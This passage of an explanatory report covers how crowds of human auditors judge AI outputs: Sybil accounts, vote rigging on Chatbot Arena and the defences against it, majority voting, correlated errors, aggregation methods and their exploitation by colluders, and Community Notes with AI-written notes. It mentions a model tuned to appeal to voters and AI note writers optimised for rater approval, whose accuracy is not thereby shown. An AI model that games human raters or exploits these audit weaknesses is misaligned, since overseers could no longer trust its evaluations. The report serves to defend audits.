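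An identity check does little against any of this. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) points out that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", while participants report routinely using chatbots for study tasks. The check shows that a real person holds the account, but that person can still give the question to a chatbot.

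### One person with many accounts

Having several accounts judge each output protects an audit against a liar only if the accounts belong to different people. Suppose an open crowd has 90 honest auditors, and three randomly chosen accounts judge each output by majority vote. A liar with one account can never outvote the other two. If the number and care of the honest auditors stay the same, a liar with ten accounts controls the majority on about 2.6% of the outputs, and a liar with 90 accounts controls it on half of them.

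John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analysed this fake-account attack. On a network of strangers, participants see only accounts and cannot tell how many people are behind them. The paper showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one participant can pose as several except under unrealistic conditions. For example, participants could try to prove they are separate by each solving a difficult computing problem at the same moment, but this fails if one of them has enough computing power to solve several at once.

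In practice, somebody has to check identities, or each account has to cost too much to buy in large numbers. Whoever checks identities decides who may judge, which makes them the kind of central authority that a decentralized audit is supposed to avoid. Charging for accounts avoids this problem but favours wealthy attackers over poor honest auditors.

Related internet addresses, like those Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, can be a sign of fake accounts, but they are weak evidence on their own because families, students and colleagues often share a connection. An organizer can investigate the accounts before excluding them, and meanwhile avoid assigning them the same output.

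### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a hard case because it lets the public vote. The site hides the models' names from voters and ranks the models by their votes. Developers care about the rankings, and in 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made this clearer and that the site was changing its rules in response. Every vote for that model may have been sincere, and no check on voters would remove the advantage a model can gain by appealing to tastes they share.

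Two papers at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, used records of past votes to simulate dishonest voting on Chatbot Arena. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that roughly a thousand false votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that hundreds could be enough. The site's operators told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, since a successful attack might go unnoticed. In *Preventing cheating*, dylanebert reports that users of another voting site, 3D Arena, tried to skew votes against certain models, even though the site had recently begun to require a login. The operator then excluded some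 users' votes.

#### What each defence costs an attacker

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to an attacker's bill:

total cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + preparation

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per request or vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that the whole attack would then cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. The real site has always had some defences, so an attack on it would have cost more.

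For example, an attacker who needs 30,000 actions on a site that allows 100 per account needs 300 accounts. At a hypothetical price of $5 each, these cost $1,500. The organizer can double that cost by halving the limit or by making accounts twice as expensive.

Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, because each one needs its own email address, phone number or social-media profile. Honest users usually have one already, so they face no extra expense. However, they may behave differently when they are not anonymous, which would make the votes less representative of ordinary use.

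Rate limits force the attacker to buy more accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest users' behaviour, for instance on the number of requests the median user makes. A limit that low would also restrict the more active half of honest users, who probably supply most of the votes.

Bot checks make attackers pay for each action. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for a program, is a cheap way to do this, but commercial services solve CAPTCHAs for a fee. It can cost the attacker much more if the site ignores repeated requests. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing a new request for every action would cost the attacker about $2.20 each time, or $66,000 for the 30,000 actions in the example. LMArena, as the site was then called, strengthened its filters for repeated requests and for replies that reveal which model wrote them in July 2025, according to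 its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

#### Finding abnormal voters

The operator can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate from past votes how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice. They multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a user's whole series of votes, and compare it with the probabilities of simulated series from honest users. If fewer than 1% of the simulated series are as unlikely as the real one, they flag the user.

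For example, if honest users prefer a certain model in 30% of its comparisons, the chance that one of them votes for it in all of three comparisons is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). For four comparisons the chance is 0.8%, low enough to flag the account as suspicious. The test needs several votes from the same account, so it works poorly unless the site also makes accounts hard to get.

The test caught simulated attackers who voted at random when their chosen model was not involved. It failed against those who followed the public ranking in these other votes, because they looked like ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues therefore tried publishing a slightly altered ranking, which exposed attackers who copied it. Larger alterations exposed them more reliably but made the ranking less accurate for honest users.

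A 1% threshold also means the test wrongly flags up to one in a hundred honest users. Among 100,000 honest users, that could be 1,000 people, mostly those who disagree with the majority, whether or not they are right.

#### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, last updated in March 2026, allows each person one account and forbids bad-faith votes, paid votes and automated access. To open an account, users need a Google login or a confirmed email address, and Arena does not accept temporary addresses. But Arena does not list text comparisons among the features that require a login. Its *FAQ* invites people to vote as often as they like, although only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count towards the ranking.

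Arena also limits how often people can use each model and the site as a whole. In August 2026 it was testing a daily allowance of credits instead, which didn't apply to text and coding comparisons. Arena evidently wants plenty of votes, and a stricter limit would block honest votes as well as dishonest ones.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model joins the ranking once its score has stabilized, after at least 1,000 votes and usually more. A higher minimum would make it harder to push a new model up or down the ranking, because each false vote would carry less weight. Arena also publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation and search the published votes for irregularities.

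Arena also corrects for some errors that honest voters share. In May 2026 it began to count votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the reply on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena adjusted its calculation for both biases, which it could do because it knows where each reply appeared and which company made each model. It has no comparable record of which replies were false but convincing, so it can't correct for those in the same way.

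### The price of checking identities

Huang, Nasr and colleagues think it is almost impossible to stop a wealthy attacker, who could hire many real people to vote. But hiring people is slower and riskier than opening accounts, because any of them might reveal the attack. To force attackers to hire people, an organizer has to check that each account belongs to a separate person, typically with a government ID. For expert work, the organizer can also confirm qualifications, as Verily did with its physicians.

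The first drawback of identity checks is the loss of privacy. Outlier asks workers for an ID, a phone number and tax information. According to DeleteMe, which sells privacy services and so has an interest in the subject, Outlier may share personal data with parties including business partners, customers, advertising networks and law enforcement. Some people who would make good auditors will refuse those terms. An organizer can reduce the privacy risk by having a separate firm check the documents and report only that the person is real and has no other account.

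Identity checks also exclude honest people. A worker without the right papers fails the check however good their work is, and a ban on a whole country shuts out careful auditors there and gives them a reason to buy an account from another country. Much of the trade that AlgorithmWatch found exists because companies pay different wages in different countries. Paying everyone the same for the same verdict would remove much of the incentive to trade accounts without collecting any documents, but it would cost more and would not deter an attacker who wants to change the result.

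Strict checks can leave a smaller and more uniform group of auditors, who are more likely to share errors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues write that using known auditors for public rankings gives the organizer more control over qualifications and backgrounds, but that these auditors' judgments may not reflect how people really use the systems. They cite earlier research in which Mechanical Turk workers and school teachers rated AI-written text very differently.

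In the invented case, better screening might raise each auditor's accuracy on the 970 ordinary answers from 80% to 90%. A single auditor would then pass seven of the 70 detectable wrong answers instead of 14, but would still pass all 30 plausible ones, so false passes would fall from 44 to 37. If the remaining auditors were also so alike that ten more wrong answers fooled all of them, false passes would rise to 46, slightly more than before the screening.

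How thoroughly it is worth checking auditors' identities therefore depends on the harm a false verdict could do. For a public ranking that collects thousands of votes, a confirmed email address and a rate limit may be enough. When verdicts will be used to train a model or clear a medical product for use, the organizer has much more reason to verify every auditor's identity. It can then recruit from different countries, professions and employers so that the auditors who pass the check don't all have the same blind spots.

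## Choosing how many auditors judge each output

Even honest, careful auditors make mistakes, so organizers often have several people judge each output and accept the majority's judgment. How much this helps depends on how often each auditor errs and whether the auditors err on the same outputs.

### Majority votes and Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose each auditor misjudges an output with probability *e*, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two auditors err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. With *e* = 0.2, the probability is:

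3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

The binomial formula extends this to any odd number *k* of auditors:

P(majority wrong) = sum of C(*k*, *j*) × *e*^*j* × (1 − *e*)^(*k* − *j*), for *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

Here *j* is the number of auditors who err, and C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick them. The formula gives 5.8% for five auditors and 3.3% for seven. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) use the formula in reverse to find the smallest odd number of human annotators that keeps the error below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1%, that number is five if each auditor errs 10% of the time, 13 if each errs 20%, and well over 100 if each errs 40%.

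The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. A majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, lay readers accepted 87% of the low-accuracy medical answers. If each such answer fooled 87% of readers, a majority of seven would accept more than 99% of the answers.

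Auditors who work alone can still fail Condorcet's independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes still have common causes, such as the same evidence, training or noisy room. In an audit, the common cause may be a wrong but well-argued AI answer. The entry describes a later theorem that allows for misleading cases. Under its assumptions, a larger group is still more reliable, but its accuracy approaches only the share of cases in which the evidence favours the right answer, plus half the share in which it favours neither answer. In the invented case of 1,000 medical answers, 30 mislead everyone, so the limit is 97%.

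### What extra auditors achieve in the invented case

| Auditors per answer | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | False passes | False alarms | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 44 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 63 | 37 | 94 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 66 | 34 | 52 | 5,000 |
| 7 | 68 | 32 | 30 | 7,000 |

However many auditors the organizer adds, they never catch more than 70 wrong answers. Extra auditors mostly reduce false alarms, because most of the answers are correct. Going from one auditor to three takes 2,000 more verdicts and removes 86 false alarms and about seven false passes, which is roughly 300 verdicts for each additional wrong answer caught. Going from five auditors to seven takes nearly 1,200 for each one.

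Under a stricter quorum, where all three auditors have to pass an answer, they catch 69 of the 70 detectable wrong answers, but false alarms rise to 439. The 30 plausible wrong answers still get through.

Malicious auditors can cancel much of the gain. Suppose each seat on a panel of seven has a one-in-five chance of going to someone who always votes pass. The auditor in a given seat then rejects a detectable wrong answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the panel catches about 55 wrong answers, one fewer than a single honest auditor. The panel would need 19 such seats to catch as many as three honest auditors do. False alarms fall from 30 to about 14, so an organizer who hears mainly developers' complaints about unfair rejections might think the audit had improved.

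Adding auditors helps as long as most votes on a detectable wrong answer are right. Honest auditors are right only 80% of the time, so when more than 37.5% of auditors are malicious, the honest auditors' correct votes make up less than half of all votes. Beyond that point, adding auditors from the same pool makes the result worse.

### When auditors make the same mistakes

Statisticians measure how far two auditors err together with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same outputs. To see what correlation does to a panel, consider the share of its members who misjudge an output. If *k* auditors err independently, the variance of that share, which measures how much chance moves it, is *e*(1 − *e*)/*k*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The panel's average is therefore only as precise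 as that of a smaller, independent panel with this many members:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Seven auditors with a correlation *r* of 0.3 are worth 7/2.8 = 2.5 independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, here about 3.3, so even a thousand such auditors would be worth fewer than four independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed in a general model that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones.

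Ignoring correlation can also lead an organizer to treat a difference between AI systems as real when it may be due to chance. Seven correlated verdicts on each of 100 outputs provide less evidence than 700 independent observations. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose the better answer in many pairs, then drew repeated samples of 100 pairs. In up to 28% of the samples, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. In mathematics, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

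### What the effective number hides

An average correlation can hide a large difference between correct and wrong outputs. Over all 1,000 answers in the invented case, the correlation between two auditors' errors is 0.11, which makes seven auditors worth 4.3 independent ones. But the correlation is zero on the 900 correct answers, where the seven are worth the full seven, and 0.55 on the 100 wrong answers, where they are worth 1.6. An organizer worried about false passes should therefore calculate the correlation on wrong outputs alone, using the ground truth from a re-audit.

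Groups of auditors whose errors are equally correlated can have very different majority error rates, a point that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits to Kaniovski. Suppose three auditors each misjudge 200 of 1,000 outputs, and each pair errs together on 88 of them, which gives a correlation of 0.3. If the 88 outputs are the same for every pair, the majority is wrong on 88 outputs, fewer than the 104 expected from independent auditors. If each pair errs together on a different 88, the majority is wrong on 264, and the organizer would do better to use any one of the three auditors alone.

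The effective number also doesn't measure how good the auditors are. On 400 pairs of answers, Hossain and colleagues found that three leading AI models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Ten judges made from five smaller models were equivalent to 3.75, but their majority was right only 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong. The researchers therefore warn against using the effective number to predict accuracy.

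### Measured correlations

Most of the measurements concern AI judges, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also includes an estimate for people. It used datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item, judging either whether one sentence follows from another or which of two explanations is more plausible. Kohli calculated that ten of these labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. For nine AI models the correlation was 0.33 to 0.39, so their nine labels were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones.

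The human estimate is probably too favourable for an audit. Kohli treated the majority answer of the same 100 people as correct, so the estimate leaves out any mistake that most of them made. These people were also labelling short texts, and a long AI answer that argues for a wrong conclusion could well produce more shared errors.

People and AI models often miss different things. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with language models on written medical cases. The models' lists of diagnoses omitted the correct one in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30 to 38% of those cases, an individual physician named it. The study tested diagnosis rather than auditing, and a physician who first reads a model's persuasive wrong answer may be less likely to think of the right one.

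Choosing judges from different sources doesn't guarantee different errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 versions of AI judges to check product data. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges built on the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Kohli found almost the same correlation within families as between them, and Hossain and colleagues found no advantage in using leading models from different companies. None of these comparisons involved people, but an organizer who recruits auditors from different countries or professions has the same reason to check whether their errors differ.

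### Adding auditors only after a disagreement

An organizer can get the same results as a three-person panel for less money by starting with two auditors and calling a third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, the third could not change the result. In the invented case, this takes about 2,310 verdicts instead of 3,000. A panel of seven can stop as soon as four members agree, which reduces the number of verdicts from 7,000 to about 4,900.

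The margin of the vote also shows which outputs would benefit from more auditors. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if independent voters are each right with probability *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority in 93.8% of cases overall, but when they split 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. If auditors are each right 80% of the time, a 2–1 vote is no more reliable than a single auditor, while a unanimous vote of three is right 98.5% of the time.

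Whether the vote is to pass or to reject also matters. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that a simple majority makes the fewest errors when both answers are equally likely beforehand. In the invented case, however, nine in ten answers are correct, so of the 113 answers that three auditors reject by 2–1, about 86 are false alarms. If the organizer sends only these 113 to two more auditors and goes by the majority of all five, the roughly 230 extra verdicts remove 55 false alarms but let through about one more wrong answer. Using five auditors instead of three for every answer from the start would take 2,000 more verdicts and remove 42 false alarms, though it would also catch three more wrong answers.

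A scheme that adds auditors only when the first ones disagree gives no extra scrutiny to plausible wrong answers that they all pass. In the invented case, about 6% of the answers that three auditors pass unanimously are wrong, compared with fewer than 2% of those they pass by 2–1. Real votes may be less extreme. Kohli's nine AI judges were wrong 9.1% of the time when they were unanimous, far more than the 0.02% that independence would predict, but they were wrong much more often when they disagreed. An organizer can still save money by starting with two auditors, provided that some of the savings fund a better re-audit of randomly chosen unanimous passes.

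To save money, Liao and colleagues used a program that predicted which planned judgments would end up in the minority and cancelled them before they were made. In simulations using the records of a professional image-labelling platform, this removed 35% of repeated judgments and preserved more than 99.9% of the original majority labels. However, the results were compared with the majority labels rather than the ground truth. In an audit, such a program might cancel the judgment of the one person who would have noticed a shared error.

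Organizers who only want to estimate an AI system's overall performance, and do not have to decide about each output, may do better to judge more outputs with fewer auditors each. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which had crowdworkers test explanations of what individual parts of a neural network respond to, found that one or two people per item gave the lowest expected error for most budgets. But *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that on a set of toxicity ratings, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20 once the calculation accounted for each rater's habits across items.

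### Better or different auditors instead of more

In the invented case, one auditor who is right 90% of the time on the 970 ordinary answers does about as well as a majority of three who are right 80% of the time. Training an auditor from 80% to 90% is therefore the better investment if it costs less than two extra verdicts per answer. Adding weaker auditors to a good one can increase errors. If two auditors who are right 70% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong in 13.2% of cases, compared with 10% for the best auditor alone. Weighted voting, which gives reliable auditors more say, can reduce this problem.

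Weaker judges may be worth adding if they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading AI models with five smaller ones, which were much less accurate but shared few errors with them. Adding the smaller models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Some of that gain may come only from eliminating ties, which the researchers counted as wrong and which cannot occur with 11 judges. The three best models alone were more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested.

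Only auditors who can recognize the 30 plausible wrong answers can raise the number caught above 70. Suppose some auditors have a drug database that lets them judge these answers as well as the others, so that they are right 80% of the time on all 1,000, independently of one another. If one of them joins two ordinary auditors, the panel still passes all 30, because the ordinary auditors outvote the third every time. If two of them join one ordinary auditor, the panel rejects a plausible wrong answer only when both of them reject it, which happens for about 19 of the 30. This panel catches about 82 wrong answers in total, more than any number of ordinary auditors could.

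If the organizer can provide only one auditor with the database per answer, it can re-audit the answers that this auditor rejects and the other two pass. There would be about 141 of these, and about 26 would be wrong, including 24 of the 30 plausible wrong answers. The re-auditors would also need the database, or they would pass the same 24 again.

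## Combining verdicts when some auditors are unreliable or collude

A simple majority vote gives a careless or dishonest auditor as much weight as a good one. When the same auditors judge many outputs, the organizer can often do better by using their votes to estimate who tends to be right and giving those auditors more weight.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene published the standard way of doing this in 1979. An organizer who knew the true verdicts could count each auditor's mistakes, and one who knew how often each auditor errs could work out the most likely verdicts. At the start the organizer knows neither, so the method begins with a guess and improves it:

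1. Guess the true verdicts, for example by taking the majority.
2. Treat the guess as true and estimate how often each auditor rejects correct outputs and passes wrong ones.
3. Use these error rates to calculate how likely each output is to be wrong.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

In this small invented example, five auditors judge eight outputs (P means pass, R means reject):

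| Output | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Chance of being wrong after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | R | P | P | P | 3% |
| 2 | P | P | R | R | P | P | 6% |
| 3 | P | P | P | R | R | P | 6% |
| 4 | P | P | P | P | R | P | 3% |
| 5 | R | R | P | R | R | R | 87% |
| 6 | R | R | R | P | R | R | 87% |
| 7 | R | R | R | R | P | R | 87% |
| 8 | R | R | P | P | P | P | 62% |

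The majority passes five outputs. A and B each reject one of those five, while C, D and E each reject two. Of the three outputs that the majority rejects, A and B pass none, and the others pass one each. Eight outputs are too few to show that any auditor is infallible, so a sensible correction is to add one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to each count. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 2/7 for A and B and 3/7 for the others, and the estimated false-pass rate is 1/5 for A and B and 2/5 for the others.

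Step 3 combines these rates:

odds that an output is wrong = (number wrong / number correct) × the product, over all auditors, of P(verdict if wrong) / P(verdict if correct)

For output 8, the starting odds of being wrong are 3/5. A rejection by A or B is 2.8 times as likely for a wrong output as for a correct one (4/5 divided by 2/7). A pass by C, D or E is 0.7 times as likely (2/5 divided by 4/7). The odds are therefore 0.6 × 2.8² × 0.7³ = 1.61, which is a 62% chance that the output is wrong. The two auditors with good records outweigh the three with poor ones. The second round uses this 62% chance to re-estimate how reliable each auditor is. This lowers the estimated reliability of C, D and E further, and the probability that output 8 is wrong rises to 82%.

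The method also handles well some bad auditors who look good on plain accuracy. A free rider who passes everything has no influence, because a pass is equally likely for correct and wrong outputs and so multiplies the odds by 1. A lone liar who reverses every verdict becomes useful, because the method comes to count each of those verdicts as evidence for its opposite.

Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, explain that the method assumes each auditor has constant error rates and that, given the true verdict, auditors make mistakes independently of one another. Even if these assumptions hold, the repeated steps are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one may exist. A bad first guess can therefore lead to a bad final answer.

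### Coalitions and shared errors

A coalition can exploit this dependence on the first guess. Suppose seven auditors judge each output, and half of the outputs are wrong. Four auditors are honest and right 80% of the time. The other three know the true verdicts and agree to give the false verdict on a random half of the outputs and the true one on the rest.

On a targeted output, the majority is right only if all four honest auditors are right, which happens 41% of the time. The first guess matches the coalition's verdict on the other 59% of its targets and on nearly all the remaining outputs. Measured against that guess, each colluder appears to be right 79% of the time and each honest auditor 71%. The next step therefore gives the three colluders' joint verdict odds of about 58 to 1, but gives the opposing verdict only 33 to 1 even when all four honest auditors support it. The coalition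 now wins on every target, so the method does worse than a simple majority.

Traganitis and Giannakis look for coalitions before combining the votes. They calculate how often each pair of auditors agrees. If honest auditors err independently, their agreement rates follow a mathematical pattern that a coalition's rates generally do not fit, and a program can use this pattern to split the auditors into two groups. To decide which group is honest, the organizer needs either one trusted auditor or the assumption that most auditors are honest. The program then reduces the suspect group's votes to a single vote.

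For pass-or-fail verdicts, this approach needs at least five honest auditors. If a trusted auditor can identify them, the approach can in principle cope with a much larger number of colluders. But it assumes that colluders can't see the honest auditors' votes, so an organizer who uses it should keep votes secret until everyone has finished.

Sometimes the organizer has only one set of votes, from auditors with no track record. For cases where up to *k* experts may be lying, *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) proposes dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averaging the rest. If seven auditors vote 4–3 to pass and up to two may be lying, the organizer drops two passes and two rejections. That leaves two passes and one rejection, for an estimated 67% chance that the output is correct.

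Guo and Kong prove that this rule minimizes the worst-case gap between the organizer's average error and that of someone who knows which experts are honest and how their errors are related. The proof assumes that experts are equally accurate and that the share of liars is limited, but it allows honest experts' errors to be correlated in any way. The gap depends on the share of liars and not on the number of experts, so a larger panel does not remove it.

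Dawid-Skene fails when auditors share errors, even if they are all honest. In the invented case of 1,000 medical answers, all seven auditors pass the same 219 or so answers, and 30 of those (14%) are the plausible wrong ones. Because the method assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, it would put the chance that an answer passed by all seven is wrong at about 1 in 200,000. If an auditor with a drug database rejected some of the 30, the method would count those rejections as false alarms and give that auditor's verdicts slightly less weight.

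### A few trusted judgments against a hostile majority

Votes alone cannot identify the honest auditors when most auditors may be hostile. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a small number of the organizer's own judgments can make up for this. In its model, an unknown fraction α of the auditors is reliable. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The organizer assigns each auditor a random selection of outputs to rate, then rates a few random outputs after all the auditors' ratings are in. The aim is to find the best fraction β of the outputs.

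The algorithm depends on reliable auditors roughly agreeing about which outputs are best. If they make up 20% of all auditors, they form one of at most five separate groups of that size. The organizer can keep the group whose choices best match the organizer's own ratings.

Finding the groups is difficult because two auditors will rarely have rated the same output. Steinhardt and colleagues arrange the ratings in a large, mostly empty table with a row for each auditor and a column for each output. A program fills in which outputs each auditor would probably choose as the best. It tries to match the existing ratings while keeping the number of different patterns among the rows small, which it does by limiting the table's nuclear norm. Reliable auditors end up with similar rows even if they rated none of the same outputs. The program has to select the same share of outputs in every row, which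 stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving half the outputs the highest possible rating.

The program then scores each row by how well it matches the organizer's ratings. It averages the best-scoring fraction α of the rows and uses the result to choose the outputs.

With 99% probability, the chosen outputs are on average at most ε worse than the true best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the workloads are at least of this order:

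- for each auditor, 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴) ratings;
- for the organizer, log(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²) ratings.

Neither figure grows with the number of outputs, as long as the number of auditors grows too, but each auditor's workload can be very large. Halving the share of reliable auditors multiplies it by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16. The formulas leave out a constant factor. If that factor were 1, then with half the auditors reliable, half the outputs to be selected and a permitted error of 0.1, each auditor would have to rate 160,000 outputs and the organizer about 740. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the auditors' figure is probably higher than necessary, while the organizer's is close to the minimum. The theorem therefore shows that recovery is possible, but it doesn't provide a practical plan for an audit.

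It also explains why the organizer has to judge some outputs personally. Suppose 20 of 100 auditors are reliable. The attacker divides the other 80 into four groups of 20, and each group behaves exactly like the reliable one, except that it shuffles which outputs get which ratings. For example, when the reliable auditors praise output 12, one hostile group praises output 57 instead. All five groups are equally consistent, so the organizer can't identify the reliable one from the votes alone. The organizer can identify it by personally rating some outputs, because only the reliable group will consistently agree with those ratings.

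The proof depends on the reliable auditors being right on average and making independent errors. They only need to match the organizer on three out of five pass-or-fail judgments, and some may be harsher than others. But if the organizer considers one output clearly better than another, every reliable auditor must also tend to rate it higher. The 30 plausible wrong answers break this condition. Honest auditors pass them every time but pass correct answers only 80% of the time, so they rate the wrong answers higher. The condition must hold for every pair of outputs, so even a few such answers void the guarantee.

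The method also requires the organizer's judgment to be sound, because it measures quality by the organizer's ratings. An organizer who is fooled by the same 30 answers will choose a group of auditors who approve them.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Dawid-Skene and the method of Steinhardt and colleagues both rely on finding auditors who agree with others or with the organizer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that can find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

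The best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, so the rule selects it. Across questions on subjects including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

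Suppose an organizer applies the rule to a persuasive but wrong AI answer. Of the auditors, 70% pass it and predict that 90% will do so, while the other 30% notice the error, reject the answer and predict that 75% will pass it. The average prediction is that 85.5% will pass it. Because the actual share is lower, the rule rejects the answer even though most auditors passed it.

The surprisingly popular method is one of the few voting rules that can correct a shared error, but it needs a minority who know better and understand why the others are wrong. If every auditor passes the 30 plausible answers, rejection gets no votes, so it cannot be surprisingly popular.

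Colluders can also exploit the rule easily. Suppose honest auditors pass a correct answer 80% of the time and predict on average that 75% will pass it, so the rule accepts it. If one auditor in ten is instead a colluder who votes to reject the answer and predicts that everyone else will pass it, the share of passes falls to 72% and the average prediction rises to 77.5%. The rule then rejects a correct answer that a simple majority would have passed. The rule therefore suits a vetted expert panel better than an open crowd.

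### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The rating model is called a bridging algorithm because it requires this agreement rather than a simple majority.

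Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation. Several of them work on Community Notes. The model predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as:

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating and *i*ᵤ is the user's general leniency. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the program infers from past ratings. This scale usually corresponds to political orientation. The product of the two numbers is high when the user and the note are on the same side. The note's own score, *i*ₙ, is what remains after accounting for these other terms, and it normally has to exceed 0.40 for the note to appear.

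The program chooses all these numbers together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real ratings, plus a penalty for large values. The penalty pulls a note's score towards zero until the note has enough ratings.

Suppose 90 users at +0.5 on the scale rate a note helpful and 10 users at −0.5 rate it unhelpful. In a majority vote, the note would get 90%. The model in effect fits a straight line through the ratings and takes the line's height at the middle of the scale, here 0.5. Subtracting an average rating of 0.17 gives the note a score of 0.33 before the penalty, which is too low. If the other 10 users had also rated it helpful, the line would be flat at 1 and the score would be 0.83.

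#### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, so the people who rate those notes are auditing AI outputs. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system from inside the company. A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 notes, such as having working links in at least 95% of its notes. After that, it can propose up to 500 notes a day, depending on how people rate its notes. X labels the notes as AI-generated, and human ratings determine which ones appear.

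In June 2026, the company's own writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that people rated helpful enough to appear, while using 22% of all ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that 14.1% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human-written ones.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Of the AI notes, 13.1% reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes often came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.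 Users on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes more favourably on average, although the advantage was smallest on the right.

These figures show that people with different views like AI notes, but they do not measure whether the notes are true. Miller and colleagues cite a study, done before AI systems wrote notes on X, in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The company's AI note writer learns from past ratings. It drafts several notes, selects those that a model predicts people will find helpful, and deletes notes that are doing badly. This resembles the training on human approval that Wen and colleagues studied, so the accuracy of AI notes should be checked separately.

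#### Faking agreement and suppressing notes

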